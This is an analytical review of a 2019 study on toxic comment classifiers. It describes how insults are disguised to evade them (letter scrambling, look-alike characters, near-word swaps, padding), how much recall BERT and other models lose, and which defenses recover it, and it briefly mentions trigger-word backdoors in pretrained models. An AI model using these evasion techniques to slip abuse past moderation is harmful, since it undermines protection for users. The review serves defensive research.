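# Keita Kurita's 2019 work on making toxic comment classifiers robust to deliberate obfuscation

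## What problem did the paper take up, and what was already known?

Keita Kurita, Anna Belova and Antonios Anastasopoulos of Carnegie Mellon University released *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* as a preprint in December 2019. The paper examines how well toxic content classifiers work against people who are trying to get past them. These programs estimate whether a comment is insulting, hateful, obscene or threatening. Online platforms receive far more comments than moderators can read, so they rely on such programs for much of the sorting.

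Researchers had mostly tested toxic comment classifiers on comments from Wikipedia and Twitter. Kurita and colleagues pointed out that no toxicity filter screened those comments, so the writers had "no incentive to obfuscate". A working filter creates that incentive, and swapping one letter for an asterisk takes almost no effort. High scores on those comments may therefore be a poor guide to how well a filter works once people know it is there. The premise is a little too strong, because some people in the largest of the paper's three datasets were already masking their language. The 100 words most closely associated with toxicity in that dataset include four swear words with asterisks in them. The paper's weaker claim, that deliberate disguise is not frequent in the data, is easier to accept.

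The paper belonged to a workshop on dependable and secure machine learning that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) hosted at its main conference on February 7, 2020. The preprint's 2020 AAAI copyright line could suggest that it was a main conference paper. Shehory, Farchi and Barash (2020) collected ten revised papers from the workshop in *Engineering Dependable and Secure Machine Learning Systems*, but not this one.

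Kurita also studied a different weakness of toxic comment classifiers. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) showed that someone can plant a trigger word in a language model before publishing it, and that the word can still flip the output of a filter others later build on that model. Toxicity detection was one of the paper's three test tasks, and it reused both evaluation datasets from the 2019 paper. A footnote dedicates the 2020 paper to Kurita, who had recently died.

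### From a comment to a verdict

A classifier starts by cutting a comment into tokens, which are usually words. Before this step Kurita and colleagues put the text in lower case, removed links and collapsed long runs of a repeated letter, so that "stupiiiiddddd" became "stupid". The program then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for words with similar uses. In most of the paper's models the vectors next go through an LSTM, a network that processes tokens in order and carries information along from one to the next. Its output is a sequence of new vectors, H, which the program condenses into a single vector for the whole comment:

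h = [maxpool(H); meanpool(H); attention(H)]

The first part takes the largest value in each position, the second takes the average, and the third takes a weighted average whose weights the model learns. A small network reduces h to one number, z, and the sigmoid function turns z into a probability that the comment is toxic:

ŷ = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a z of 3 gives about 0.95.

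In the last step, the program flags a comment if its probability of being toxic reaches a threshold. For each model, the authors chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score (defined below) on the training data. Because the threshold is fixed in advance, an attacker only has to bring an insult's probability below it, not make the insult look innocent.

The paper's models differ mainly in how they represent words, and so in how a misspelling affects them. Logistic regression, the simplest, learns one weight per word and adds up the weights of the words in the comment. A misspelling that never occurred in training has no weight, so the word drops out of the sum. fastText builds a word's vector from fragments of its spelling, so it can produce a vector for a word it has no entry for. But swapping two letters changes several fragments, and the new vector may be far from the old one.

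ELMo and BERT are language models, networks that other researchers had already trained on large amounts of ordinary text. Both give each word a vector that depends on the sentence around it. ELMo computes its vectors from the letters of each word. The authors left ELMo itself almost unchanged and trained an LSTM classifier on top of it. BERT splits unfamiliar words into pieces from a fixed list, so a misspelled word becomes a different set of pieces, and it relates every piece to every other. For BERT, the authors adjusted all of the model's weights and predicted toxicity from a single summary vector, without an LSTM. They also added a fifth model of their own, the Contextual Denoising Autoencoder (CDAE), which they trained to recover disguised words.

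### Scores and datasets

Suppose a site receives 1,000 comments, 100 of them toxic, and a classifier flags 120, of which 80 are toxic. Recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags, here 80/100 = 0.80. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, here 80/120 ≈ 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.80 × 0.67 / (0.80 + 0.67) ≈ 0.73, and it is low whenever either is low.

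AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, so it does not depend on the threshold. The example contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, and if the toxic comment scores higher in 85,500 of them, the AUC is 0.95. If the toxic writers then disguise their words and 40 of the 80 detected comments fall below the threshold, recall halves to 0.40. The AUC may barely change, because those 40 comments can still score higher than nearly all the non-toxic ones.

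The larger of the two evaluation datasets, Jigsaw 2018, consists of comments from the talk pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Crowd workers labeled each comment for general toxicity and for narrower categories such as threats, insults and identity hate. The dataset has about 159,000 training comments and 64,000 test comments, and 9.5% of them are toxic.

OffensEval 2019 is a dataset of tweets from a competition on detecting offensive language that Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues ran (*SemEval-2019 Task 6*, 2019), and 115 teams submitted results. *SOLID* (2020), which presents a later and larger dataset of the same type, gives the size of OffensEval 2019 as 13,241 training tweets and 860 test tweets. About a third of the tweets are labeled offensive, a label that covers plain swearing as well as insults and threats. The organizers gathered half of the tweets with political keywords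 because, as *Offensive Language Detection on Social Media Using XLNet* (2025) explains, political content tends to contain more offensive language, so the share of offensive tweets in the dataset is not an estimate of the share on Twitter.

The tweet results are imprecise because the test set is small. At a rate of one in three, it contains fewer than 300 offensive tweets, so a recall of 0.72 has a sampling error of plus or minus five or six percentage points. The Wikipedia test set has about 6,000 toxic comments, which reduces the margin to under one point.

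On undisguised text the four existing models scored as follows. Kurita and colleagues did not print precision, but it follows from recall and F1.

| Model | Jigsaw recall | Jigsaw precision | Jigsaw F1 | Jigsaw AUC | OffensEval recall | OffensEval precision | OffensEval F1 | OffensEval AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.54 | 0.652 | 0.959 | 0.621 | 0.62 | 0.619 | 0.813 |
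| fastText | 0.902 | 0.54 | 0.674 | 0.973 | 0.633 | 0.71 | 0.670 | 0.850 |
| ELMo | 0.887 | 0.52 | 0.654 | 0.970 | 0.596 | 0.70 | 0.644 | 0.843 |
| BERT | 0.914 | 0.55 | 0.685 | 0.974 | 0.721 | 0.74 | 0.730 | 0.889 |

BERT scores highest on every measure, though only slightly above fastText on the Wikipedia comments. The precision column shows that nearly half of the Wikipedia comments each model flagged were labeled harmless, so the high recall there comes partly from flagging comments readily. On the tweets, the models flagged more selectively and missed more toxic ones, even though no toxic words had been disguised yet.

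### What earlier researchers had found

Deliberate obfuscation had been known to fool toxicity classifiers for almost three years when Kurita's work appeared. In February 2017, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, took nine sample phrases from the website of Perspective, a toxicity scorer that Google and its sister unit Jigsaw had just launched. Small misspellings or stray punctuation in the abusive words lowered the phrases' scores from between 79% and 91% to between 2% and 20%. An edit that worked in one phrase tended to work in others, so an attacker could build a dictionary of such edits.

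Hosseini and colleagues edited nine phrases by hand, which is enough to show that such failures exist but not how common they are. They also found the system somewhat robust to random misspellings. Their attacker had to keep trying edits and checking the score, and Kurita and colleagues' main objection to the earlier attacks was that a commenter on a real site may never see a score. Hosseini and colleagues doubted that anyone could train a model on every variant of every word as a defense, and they expected a spell checker to raise more false alarms.

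Translation researchers had found the same weakness in their own systems, where ordinary typing errors were enough to cause failures without any deliberate attack. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, fed misspelled text to translation systems and measured the output in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. The score of one German-to-English system that built its words from letters fell from 34.8 to 14.0 on errors that real people had made, and to 9.3 when the researchers swapped two letters in each longer word.

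They also trained systems on misspelled text, and the results depended heavily on how closely the training errors matched the test errors. A simple French-to-English model trained on artificial keyboard slips improved from 4.3 to 29.8 on text with the same kind of error, but only from 12.6 to 13.2 on text with natural errors. A stronger model trained on a mixture of errors was robust to several kinds. Kurita and colleagues concluded from this work that artificial errors do not prepare a model for natural ones. But *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) had already reported a significant benefit from such training on text with many natural misspellings.

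Another option is to leave the classifier unchanged and correct the text before classification. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018), in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, put a filter in front of Perspective that searched for approximate matches to a list of toxic terms and restored the normal spelling. They generated 1,000 disguised versions of each of 24 toxic comments at two levels of distortion. Without the filter, Perspective's average score fell to around 0.5 or lower for 18 of the 24 comments at the lighter level and for 22 at the heavier one. With the filter, most averages returned to within 0.03 of the original score, but processing took roughly twice as long.

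However, the test favored the filter, because Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano compiled its list from the toxic words in those same 24 comments and generated the disguises with the scheme it was built to undo. The filter would not have repaired an insult missing from the list. Kurita and colleagues knew the method from an earlier paper by Rojas-Galeano and criticized its dependence on hand-written rules.

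The closest predecessor is *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018), which Kurita and colleagues do not cite. Gröndahl and colleagues rebuilt seven hate speech detectors from published work and ran six automatic attacks on each, including typos, changes to word boundaries and harmless words added at the end. None of the attacks needed access to a model's internals, and most needed no knowledge of its training data. Gröndahl and colleagues had the same motive as Kurita and colleagues, writing that earlier studies had considered only "naive adversaries" who make no attempt to avoid detection.

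Their results anticipate much of the 2019 paper. For a network trained on tweets, F1 on hateful text fell from 0.70 to 0.40 with typos and to 0.27 with appended common words. Adversarial training, or adding disguised examples to the training data, brought these scores back to 0.66 and 0.68. It barely helped the word-based detectors when spaces between words were removed, and their scores stayed at or near zero. At least one attack made every word-based model fail completely, while the two models that worked from short runs of letters never fell below 0.47 in the same tests.

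Appended words hurt both designs. Gröndahl and colleagues' explanation was that a comment is hateful if any part of it is hateful, however much harmless text surrounds it, but a classifier scores the comment as a whole, so enough harmless text can outweigh the insult. Spammers had exploited the same flaw in email filters years before, with "good word attacks". Gröndahl and colleagues also repeated the 2017 test of Perspective and got much higher toxicity scores on the same edited phrases, which suggested that Google had updated the system. Their own combined attack still brought the scores of all nine phrases below 0.40.

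Disguised spelling and padding were both known attacks by December 2019, and earlier work had already found that retraining helps only partly. Kurita and colleagues added a way to choose which words to disguise. They learned a lexicon of toxic words from a large public dataset of labeled comments, so they could disguise the words most likely to mark a comment as toxic without querying the classifier. Gröndahl and colleagues had altered words throughout a comment, and Hosseini and colleagues had picked the words to alter by hand. Reddy and Knight, whom the 2019 paper credits as a precedent, had mined a separate body of text in 2016 to find and replace words that reveal a writer's gender.

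The paper was also new in testing pretrained language models on disguised text. Gröndahl and colleagues had tried one such model, but only on undisguised text, where it did no better than the older detectors. By late 2019 ELMo and BERT were the leading models, and it was an open question whether their pretraining on ordinary text had made the old tricks ineffective. The CDAE was the paper's other original contribution. The rule-based filter needed a list of words to look for, and a defender who retrains on disguised text has to guess which words an attacker will disguise. The CDAE needs neither the list nor the guess, although its designers still had to anticipate how people alter letters.

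## How does the attack work, and how much do classifiers miss?

Kurita and colleagues assumed an attacker who wants to post an insult on a filtered site and knows little about the filter. The attacker cannot see the classifier's weights, gradients or scores, but can notice which comments the site flags and download public datasets of comments that people have labeled as toxic or harmless. The attack uses only the public data. The attacker disguises a comment once and does not revise it if the filter catches it. Because the procedure is model-agnostic, meaning it does not depend on the target classifier, the researchers could run the same attack against every classifier.

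### Learning which words are toxic

The attacker first needs a list of words to disguise. The authors built this toxic lexicon by training a logistic regression classifier on Jigsaw 2019, a dataset of about 1.8 million labeled comments, and taking the 50,000 tokens with the highest weights. The attack treats every other token as non-toxic. "Idiot" ranks first, followed by "idiots", "stupidity" and "stupid". Milder words such as "silly", "rubbish" and "clown" are also in the top 100.

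The list has fifty thousand tokens, far more than English has insults, so it also includes words only weakly linked to toxicity. "This", "just" and "enough" must be on it, because the attack alters all three in the paper's examples.

Kurita and colleagues mistakenly describe the Jigsaw 2019 dataset as Wikipedia comments. Jigsaw, which released the dataset, says the comments came from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that shut down in 2017. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "civil_comments"*, they appeared on about 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues introduced the labeled version in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) and reported that 8.00% of the comments were toxic. Kurita and colleagues report 7.99% in their text but 5.9% in their summary of the datasets.

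The authors learned their list from readers' comments on news articles, but it also worked on Wikipedia discussions and tweets. This makes the attack more impressive in one respect, because an attacker does not need labeled comments from the target site.

But the correct source also casts doubt on the authors' statement that no toxicity filter screened their data, because Civil Comments was a moderation system. Users had to rate other people's comments for civility before they could post, and algorithms provisionally approved or rejected comments (Nieman Lab, *By crowdsourcing moderation duties, the startup Civil is working to improve comments*, 2016). Civil Beat, a Hawaiian news site that adopted the platform, told readers that it had filters for bad language and name-calling, and that five "uncivil" ratings would stop a comment from appearing (2016). The company's co-founder estimated that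 the system rejected only about 2% of comments. Even so, people on these sites had a reason to mask their swearing, which may be why masked swear words rank so high in the lexicon. The authors' statement may still be true of the Wikipedia comments and tweets they used to test the classifiers.

### Changing the letters

For each word in a comment that is on the list, the attack picks one of three changes at random.

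- **Scrambling** keeps the first and last letters in place and shuffles the rest in groups of three. In "removing", the groups are "emo" and "vin", and one of the published examples turns the word into "rmoeivng".
- **Look-alike substitution** goes through the word letter by letter and replaces each one, with a probability of 20%, with a similar-looking character. A Greek alpha can stand in for "a", for instance, and a dollar sign for "S".
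- **Near-neighbor replacement** swaps the word for the closest different entry in a dictionary. The authors measured closeness by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one word into the other.

Any of the attack's three changes can leave a word as it was. In "idiot", scrambling shuffles only the letters "dio". They have six possible orders, one of which is the original, so the word stays unchanged with probability 1/6, or about 0.17. Look-alike substitution leaves each of the five letters unchanged with probability 0.8, so the whole word stays unchanged with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.33. If the attack picks the three changes equally often, "idiot" stays unchanged at least (1/6 + 0.8^5)/3 ≈ 16% of the time, even if near-neighbor replacement always changes it. These figures are calculated from the paper's description,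 and Kurita and colleagues did not report how often words stay unchanged.

Some short words are harder to scramble. "Jerk" survives half the time, and "fool" always does, because both of its inner letters are "o".

Near-neighbor replacement can also leave a word nearly as recognizable as before. One published example changes "weirdo" to "weirdos". If the dictionary's closest entry to "idiot" is "idiots", the attack replaces the most toxic token in the lexicon with the second most toxic. In a Spanish comment, the attack changes "una" to "UNA", which has no effect if the program later lowercases the text.

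The authors cannot have used the rule for this change as the paper states it. The stated rule swaps a word only when the distance, divided by the length of the longer word, is greater than 0.75, so the attack would replace a word only if even the closest entry shared almost none of its letters. Yet the examples include "yeah" changed to "leah", a ratio of 1/4 = 0.25, and "warrant" changed to "tarrant", 1/7 ≈ 0.14. The authors probably meant a similarity (one minus the ratio) of at least 0.75, which fits both examples. They also describe the results as common misspellings, but "Leah" is a name, and another example changes "hell" to "fell", a different word.

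### Adding distractors

The attack also pads the comment with copies of the comment's own harmless words. It splits the comment at a random point, finds the longest run of non-lexicon words that starts in each part, and repeats those runs. One altered comment in the appendix contains "need to leave America need to leave America". According to the paper's description, the copies go at the end of the comment, but in several examples they are in the middle, directly after the words they repeat.

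Distractors dilute the toxic words in a comment. In the paper's LSTM models, one part of the comment's vector is an average over its words, so a single insult among ten words accounts for a tenth of that part. Adding five more words reduces its share to a fifteenth. Another part takes the maximum, which should be harder to dilute because extra words do not lower it.

### How many toxic comments get through

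Kurita and colleagues applied both kinds of disguise to the test comments and measured recall again. None of the classifiers had been trained on disguised text.

| Model | Jigsaw 2018, undisguised | Jigsaw 2018, disguised | Change | OffensEval 2019, undisguised | OffensEval 2019, disguised | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.344 | −58.2% | 0.621 | 0.246 | −60.4% |
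| fastText | 0.902 | 0.485 | −46.2% | 0.633 | 0.350 | −44.7% |
| ELMo | 0.887 | 0.569 | −35.9% | 0.596 | 0.350 | −41.3% |
| BERT | 0.914 | 0.597 | −34.7% | 0.721 | 0.342 | −52.6% |

These are large losses. Of the 6,000 or so toxic comments in the Wikipedia test set, BERT misses roughly 500 without the attack and 2,400 with it. (Elsewhere the paper gives BERT's disguised recall on this dataset as 0.604, which makes little difference.)

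According to the paper's abstract, neural detectors lose more than 50% of their recall "in some cases". The only such case among the neural models is BERT on the tweets. The test set contains 240 offensive tweets, according to Zampieri and colleagues. BERT caught 173 of them before the attack and 82 after it, while fastText and ELMo each caught 84 after it. BERT lost the most because it started highest, and the three models performed almost equally after the attack.

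Logistic regression does worst because it ignores unfamiliar misspellings, but its recall may still be higher than expected. Kurita and colleagues found that their lexicon lacked some obvious swear words, and they suggested that a better list would make the attack stronger. The attack also often leaves listed words intact, which probably helps keep recall up.

Recall depends on the threshold, which the authors set using undisguised text. Borkan and colleagues warn that measures tied to a single threshold can mislead, because people apply different thresholds to classifier scores or use the scores only to sort comments. A platform could lower its threshold and catch some of the disguised insults again.

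The AUC figures suggest that this would have serious drawbacks. Under attack, BERT's AUC on the Wikipedia comments fell from 0.974 to 0.901, so the share of pairs in which a harmless comment outscores a toxic one rose from 2.6% to 9.9%. On the tweets, that share rose from 11.1% to 26.6%. However, Kurita and colleagues appear to have disguised the harmless test comments too, although they note that people who post harmless comments have no motive to fool the filter. The AUC under attack would therefore describe a site where everyone garbles their words. Recall avoids this problem because it is calculated only from toxic comments.

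For BERT, the authors also tested each kind of disguise separately.

| Disguise | Recall on Jigsaw 2018 | Recall on OffensEval 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.914 | 0.721 |
| Distractors only | 0.882 | 0.650 |
| Character changes only | 0.608 | 0.313 |
| Both | 0.597 or 0.604 | 0.342 |

Nearly all of the attack's effect comes from character changes. Kurita and colleagues explain that altering a toxic word removes the signal, while distractors only dilute it. About 82 tweets were detected when both disguises were used, compared with 75 for character changes alone, but the attack makes random choices, so this difference could easily be chance. The results give little reason to think that distractors add much once an attacker has changed the letters.

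Padding can still be harmful, since it did more damage than typos to one of the networks that Gröndahl and colleagues tested. Their padding added new words, whereas the distractors here repeat words already in the comment, so BERT may have faced a weak form of padding. The models and data also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Can people still see the insult?

The attack succeeds only if a reader still takes the disguised comment as an insult. To check this, Kurita and colleagues drew 200 comments from Jigsaw 2018, half of them labeled toxic, and recruited 10 native English speakers. Each person rated the toxicity of 80 comments and never saw both the original and disguised versions of the same comment. Every version received two ratings.

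The authors averaged the two ratings and compared the original with the disguised version using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences tend to go in one direction. Raters found the original more toxic 14% of the time, and the difference was not significant at the 1% level. The authors concluded that the disguises were unlikely to have removed the toxicity for human readers.

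The conclusion may well be right, but this is weak evidence for it. A harmless comment has no toxicity to lose, so including 100 of them could only make any effect look smaller. Fourteen percent of the 200 comments is 28, and if nearly all of those were toxic, more than a quarter of the 100 toxic comments could have lost some of their force. The paper does not report separate results for the toxic comments, or how often raters found the disguised version more toxic.

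A more basic statistical problem is treating a failure to find a difference as evidence that there is none. A small or noisy sample can miss a real difference. In *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) describe this problem as widespread. To support a claim of "no meaningful difference", researchers need to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. Kurita and colleagues did not do this. Their 1% significance level, stricter than the usual 5%, also made real differences harder to detect.

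This matters because other attacks have changed how people understand the text. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms, and asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning. On a scale from 1 to 5, the attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70, well below the researchers' proposed minimum of 4. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) surveyed 378 people about nine word-replacement attacks on reviews. Participants correctly labeled 88.78% of the original texts but only 71.86% of the altered ones.

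These numbers do not apply to the 2019 attack, because a bad synonym can change what a sentence means, while a misspelling mostly makes it harder to read. One strength of the 2019 rating study is that nobody saw both versions of a comment, so nobody could decode a disguised word by remembering the original.

Research on reading gives some independent support for the scrambling rule, which leaves a word's outer letters in place. *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading* cites an experiment in which moving the outer letters disrupted readers more than moving the inner ones. Scrambled text still takes more effort to read. In an eye-tracking study described in *Reading without spaces*, people read sentences with transposed letters fairly fluently, but they looked at words for longer and went back more often.

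### Would a real person write like this?

Kurita and colleagues call their attacks realistic, and their assumptions about what the attacker knows are reasonable. The disguised comments are less convincing, because someone trying to get past a filter would disguise the insults, while the attack sometimes changes harmless words instead. One comment in the appendix ends by calling some people "pathetic", the 25th most toxic word in the lexicon. The attack changes "grow" to "gorw" and "watches" to "wtcaehs" but leaves "pathetic" intact. In another comment, which contains "horrible person", it removes a letter from "person" and leaves "horrible" unchanged.

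The disguises are conspicuous, but that is less of a problem. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that altered text should look natural to people, and they excluded character-level attacks from their survey partly because readers spot them easily. That standard makes sense for a phishing email, which has to fool its reader, but an insult only has to get past the filter. Morris and colleagues make a similar exception for pirated documents, whose readers know someone has altered the file and do not care.

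More seriously, the odd choice of words could make the measured losses higher or lower than those a person working by hand would cause. Garbling ordinary words removes context that a classifier might have used, so part of the lost recall may come from damage that a real commenter would not bother to do. But a real commenter would also notice that "pathetic" was still there and could disguise it.

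Perspective's developers ran a similar test in *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022), replacing letters throughout comments at rates of up to 50%. They were more cautious about it, noting that they did not intend the altered comments as a realistic sample of attacks.

The paper does not report results for misspelling randomly chosen words or for using a much shorter lexicon. Without these comparisons, it is unclear how much of the damage comes from targeting toxic words, which is the attack's main new idea, and how much comes from misspelling a large part of the comment.

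## How do the defenses work, and how much do they recover?

Kurita and colleagues tested adversarial training and the CDAE, which gives the classifier word vectors that should change little when someone alters a word's letters. They also combined the two defenses, and then averaged the predictions of BERT and the CDAE-based classifier.

### Training on disguised text

For adversarial training, Kurita et al. ran their attack on the training comments and trained each classifier on the result. A model trained on enough comments that contain "idoit" and are labeled toxic can learn to treat the word like "idiot".

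The term often refers to a more demanding method. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Sperduti and Moreo (2025), describes versions in which the developer computes the changes that do the most damage to the model being trained. The disguises here are random and don't depend on the model, so the method is closer to what the survey calls data augmentation.

Kurita et al. objected to this defense mainly because the developer has to know the attack in advance, including the attacker's lexicon, and an attacker can easily switch to another one. They also doubted that disguises form a pattern a model can learn. In fastText, swapping two letters changes different fragments in every word, so learning about one disguised word may not help with the next. Finally, a model may overfit to the disguised text and get worse at classifying ordinary text.

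The experiments tested only the last of these worries directly. Kurita and coauthors disguised the training and test comments by the same method, so the developer had in effect guessed the attack perfectly. They report no run in which the attacker switched lexicons. Bespalov (2023), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, later reported that adversarial training can make a toxicity detector more robust even to attacks it has not seen, which suggests that a perfect guess may not be necessary. But Sperduti and Moreo point out that spelling habits change, so a set of examples goes out of date.

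Adversarial training raised logistic regression's recall on the disguised Wikipedia comments from 0.344 to 0.632, recovering 60% of what it had lost. The model has one weight per word and no understanding of spelling, so the gain must come from separate weights for disguised forms it saw in training, or from flagging comments more readily. Its recall was still the lowest of the five models. The authors noticed that the classifiers most vulnerable before adversarial training tended to do poorly after it as well, and concluded that the word vectors themselves need to be robust.

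### The Contextual Denoising Autoencoder

A denoising autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct an original from a damaged copy. The CDAE learns to predict the original words in passages where some words are disguised or missing.

A character network based on ELMo's design first turns the letters of each word into a vector. Its small filters scan short runs of letters, so even a spelling that wasn't in the training data gets a vector that reflects its letters.

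The vectors then pass through a Transformer, the type of network BERT also uses, which updates each word's vector using those of the words around it. The CDAE's Transformer has six layers, each with four attention heads (separate sets of weights that determine which other words matter). Its vectors have 128 numbers, which makes it much smaller than BERT.

During training, the authors disguised 70% of the words with the attack's letter changes and masked 10%, leaving the model only the context from which to guess a masked word. The training text was a random sample of crawled web pages together with the Jigsaw 2019 comments. The paper does not print the training objective, but the usual one for such a model is to minimize

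−Σₜ log p(xₜ | x̃₁, …, x̃_T)

where x̃₁ to x̃_T are the words after disguising and masking, and xₜ is the original word at position t. The loss is small when the model gives the original words a high probability.

Because the CDAE does not split words into pieces, every distinct word in the training text is a possible answer, and web text contains a huge number of them. To reduce the computation needed for training, the model computes each candidate word's output vector from its letters and compares the right answer with a sample of wrong ones instead of the whole vocabulary.

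The paper's example of why context matters is the word "duck", which means a bird in "the duck is swimming" but probably stands for a word one letter away in "suck my duck". A spell checker has no misspelling to correct in either phrase, and a list of banned words would have to block both or neither. The attack's near-neighbor replacements can create this kind of case.

To classify toxicity, the authors averaged the outputs of the CDAE's last four layers, joined the result to the word's fastText vector and passed it to the same LSTM classifier. They kept fastText because it improved the results, and guessed that its vectors contained more information about meaning because it was trained on much more data. As a result, half of the design still depends on vectors that misspellings disturb.

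Sperduti and Moreo list the CDAE among "double-step" methods, which correct the spelling and then classify the corrected text. This is slightly misleading, because the classifier receives the CDAE's internal vectors rather than corrected text. That could help when the right correction is uncertain, since a vector can reflect several possibilities. Kurita's paper does not report how often the CDAE recovers the right word, so it is hard to tell how well the denoising works.

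The CDAE doesn't need the attacker's lexicon because Kurita and colleagues disguised words of all kinds during its training. It does depend on known letter changes, but they considered this a smaller problem because there are only so many ways to alter a word and keep it readable.

### Results under the combined attack

Precision (P) matters here because a defense can raise recall (R) simply by flagging more comments. It follows from the printed recall and F1:

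P = F1 · R / (2R − F1)

The table uses this formula for its precision columns. "Disguised" means that the authors applied both letter changes and distractors.

| Model | Training text | Test text | Jigsaw recall | Jigsaw precision | Jigsaw F1 | Jigsaw AUC | OffensEval recall | OffensEval precision | OffensEval F1 | OffensEval AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.914 | 0.55 | 0.685 | 0.974 | 0.721 | 0.74 | 0.730 | 0.889 |
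| BERT | Ordinary | Disguised | 0.604 | 0.59 | 0.596 | 0.901 | 0.342 | 0.71 | 0.462 | 0.734 |
| BERT | Disguised | Disguised | 0.765 | 0.51 | 0.614 | 0.940 | 0.446 | 0.73 | 0.554 | 0.769 |
| CDAE | Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.894 | 0.54 | 0.677 | 0.973 | 0.742 | 0.60 | 0.665 | 0.861 |
| CDAE | Ordinary | Disguised | 0.597 | 0.60 | 0.597 | 0.918 | 0.388 | 0.63 | 0.479 | 0.747 |
| CDAE | Disguised | Disguised | 0.733 | 0.51 | 0.604 | 0.932 | 0.596 | 0.51 | 0.547 | 0.769 |
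| Ensemble | Ordinary | Disguised | 0.725 | 0.50 | 0.590 | 0.921 | 0.404 | 0.67 | 0.505 | 0.774 |
| Ensemble | Disguised | Disguised | 0.799 | 0.52 | 0.628 | 0.942 | 0.604 | 0.62 | 0.612 | 0.827 |

Like AUC, precision under attack depends on the disguised harmless comments, so it could be higher or lower on a real site.

Adversarial training recovers about half of the recall that BERT lost on the Wikipedia comments (0.161 of 0.310) and about a quarter of what it lost on the tweets (0.104 of 0.379). The CDAE recovers a little under half on the Wikipedia comments and nearly 60% on the tweets.

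Recall overstates the recovery on the Wikipedia comments. BERT recovers only a fifth of its F1 loss there and the CDAE less than a tenth, because both models also flag more harmless comments. The thresholds may be partly responsible. The authors chose them to maximize F1 on the training data, which after adversarial training presumably consisted of disguised comments. AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, shows that BERT did get better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. BERT recovers about half of its AUC loss, and the CDAE about a quarter.

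Zampieri and colleagues list 240 offensive and 620 inoffensive tweets in the test set, which is enough to work out counts. After adversarial training, the CDAE catches 143 offensive tweets instead of 93, but its false alarms rise from 55 to 140. BERT catches 107 instead of 82, and its false alarms rise only from 33 to 39. Both models have an AUC of 0.769 after this training, so the CDAE probably catches 36 more offensive tweets than BERT because it flags tweets more readily. Kurita and colleagues noticed that BERT leaned toward the non-toxic label on this dataset, though they called its recall only "slightly lower".

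Without adversarial training, the CDAE does not clearly beat an undefended BERT against the full attack. These results matter most for the paper's argument, because only in this setting does the developer not need to know the lexicon. On the Wikipedia comments, the CDAE's F1 is 0.597 and BERT's is 0.596, and BERT has marginally higher recall. The CDAE has a higher AUC (0.918 against 0.901), so it ranks disguised comments somewhat better. On the tweets, it catches 93 and BERT catches 82, a difference that could easily be chance. The CDAE's higher recall figures require adversarial training, which it was meant to make less necessary.

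### Letter changes and distractors separately

The methods that nearly tied on the Wikipedia comments have different weaknesses. Kurita and colleagues also tested each kind of obfuscation separately, with and without adversarial training on that kind.

| Disguise | Adversarial training | BERT, Jigsaw recall | CDAE, Jigsaw recall | BERT, OffensEval recall | CDAE, OffensEval recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
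| Letter changes | No | 0.608 | 0.642 | 0.313 | 0.354 |
| Letter changes | Yes | 0.697 | 0.706 | 0.529 | 0.533 |
| Distractors | No | 0.882 | 0.810 | 0.650 | 0.708 |
| Distractors | Yes | 0.904 | 0.882 | 0.650 | 0.683 |

The CDAE handles letter changes better than BERT, as intended. On the Wikipedia comments, its recall is 0.034 higher, which amounts to about 200 of the 6,000 toxic comments. After both models train on altered letters, the recall lead shrinks to 0.009, although the CDAE keeps an AUC advantage of 0.010. Kurita and coauthors attribute BERT's weakness to its fixed list of word pieces and say that it "cannot be easily remedied", but ordinary retraining closes most of the recall gap.

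Retraining against letter changes alone also lowers F1 on the Wikipedia comments, from 0.600 to 0.588 for BERT and from 0.610 to 0.596 for the CDAE. Recall and AUC both rise, so the retrained models again seem to flag comments too readily.

BERT is more robust to distractors on the Wikipedia comments, where they lower its recall by 0.032 and the CDAE's by 0.084. On the tweets the CDAE is more robust, missing 8 tweets it had caught without distractors, compared with 17 for BERT. Kurita and colleagues point out that distractors in tweets are shorter. They also suggest that the LSTM on top of the CDAE may be more sensitive to padding than BERT's attention layers, but they do not settle the question. The fastText and ELMo classifiers also use an LSTM, so testing them on distractors alone would have been an easy check, but the paper does not include that test.

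### The cost on ordinary comments

Most comments on most sites are not deliberately obfuscated, so a defense also has to work on ordinary text. Adversarial training lowered F1 on ordinary text in all four cases.

| Model | Jigsaw F1 before | Jigsaw F1 after | OffensEval F1 before | OffensEval F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.685 | 0.653 | 0.730 | 0.685 |
| CDAE | 0.677 | 0.651 | 0.665 | 0.655 |

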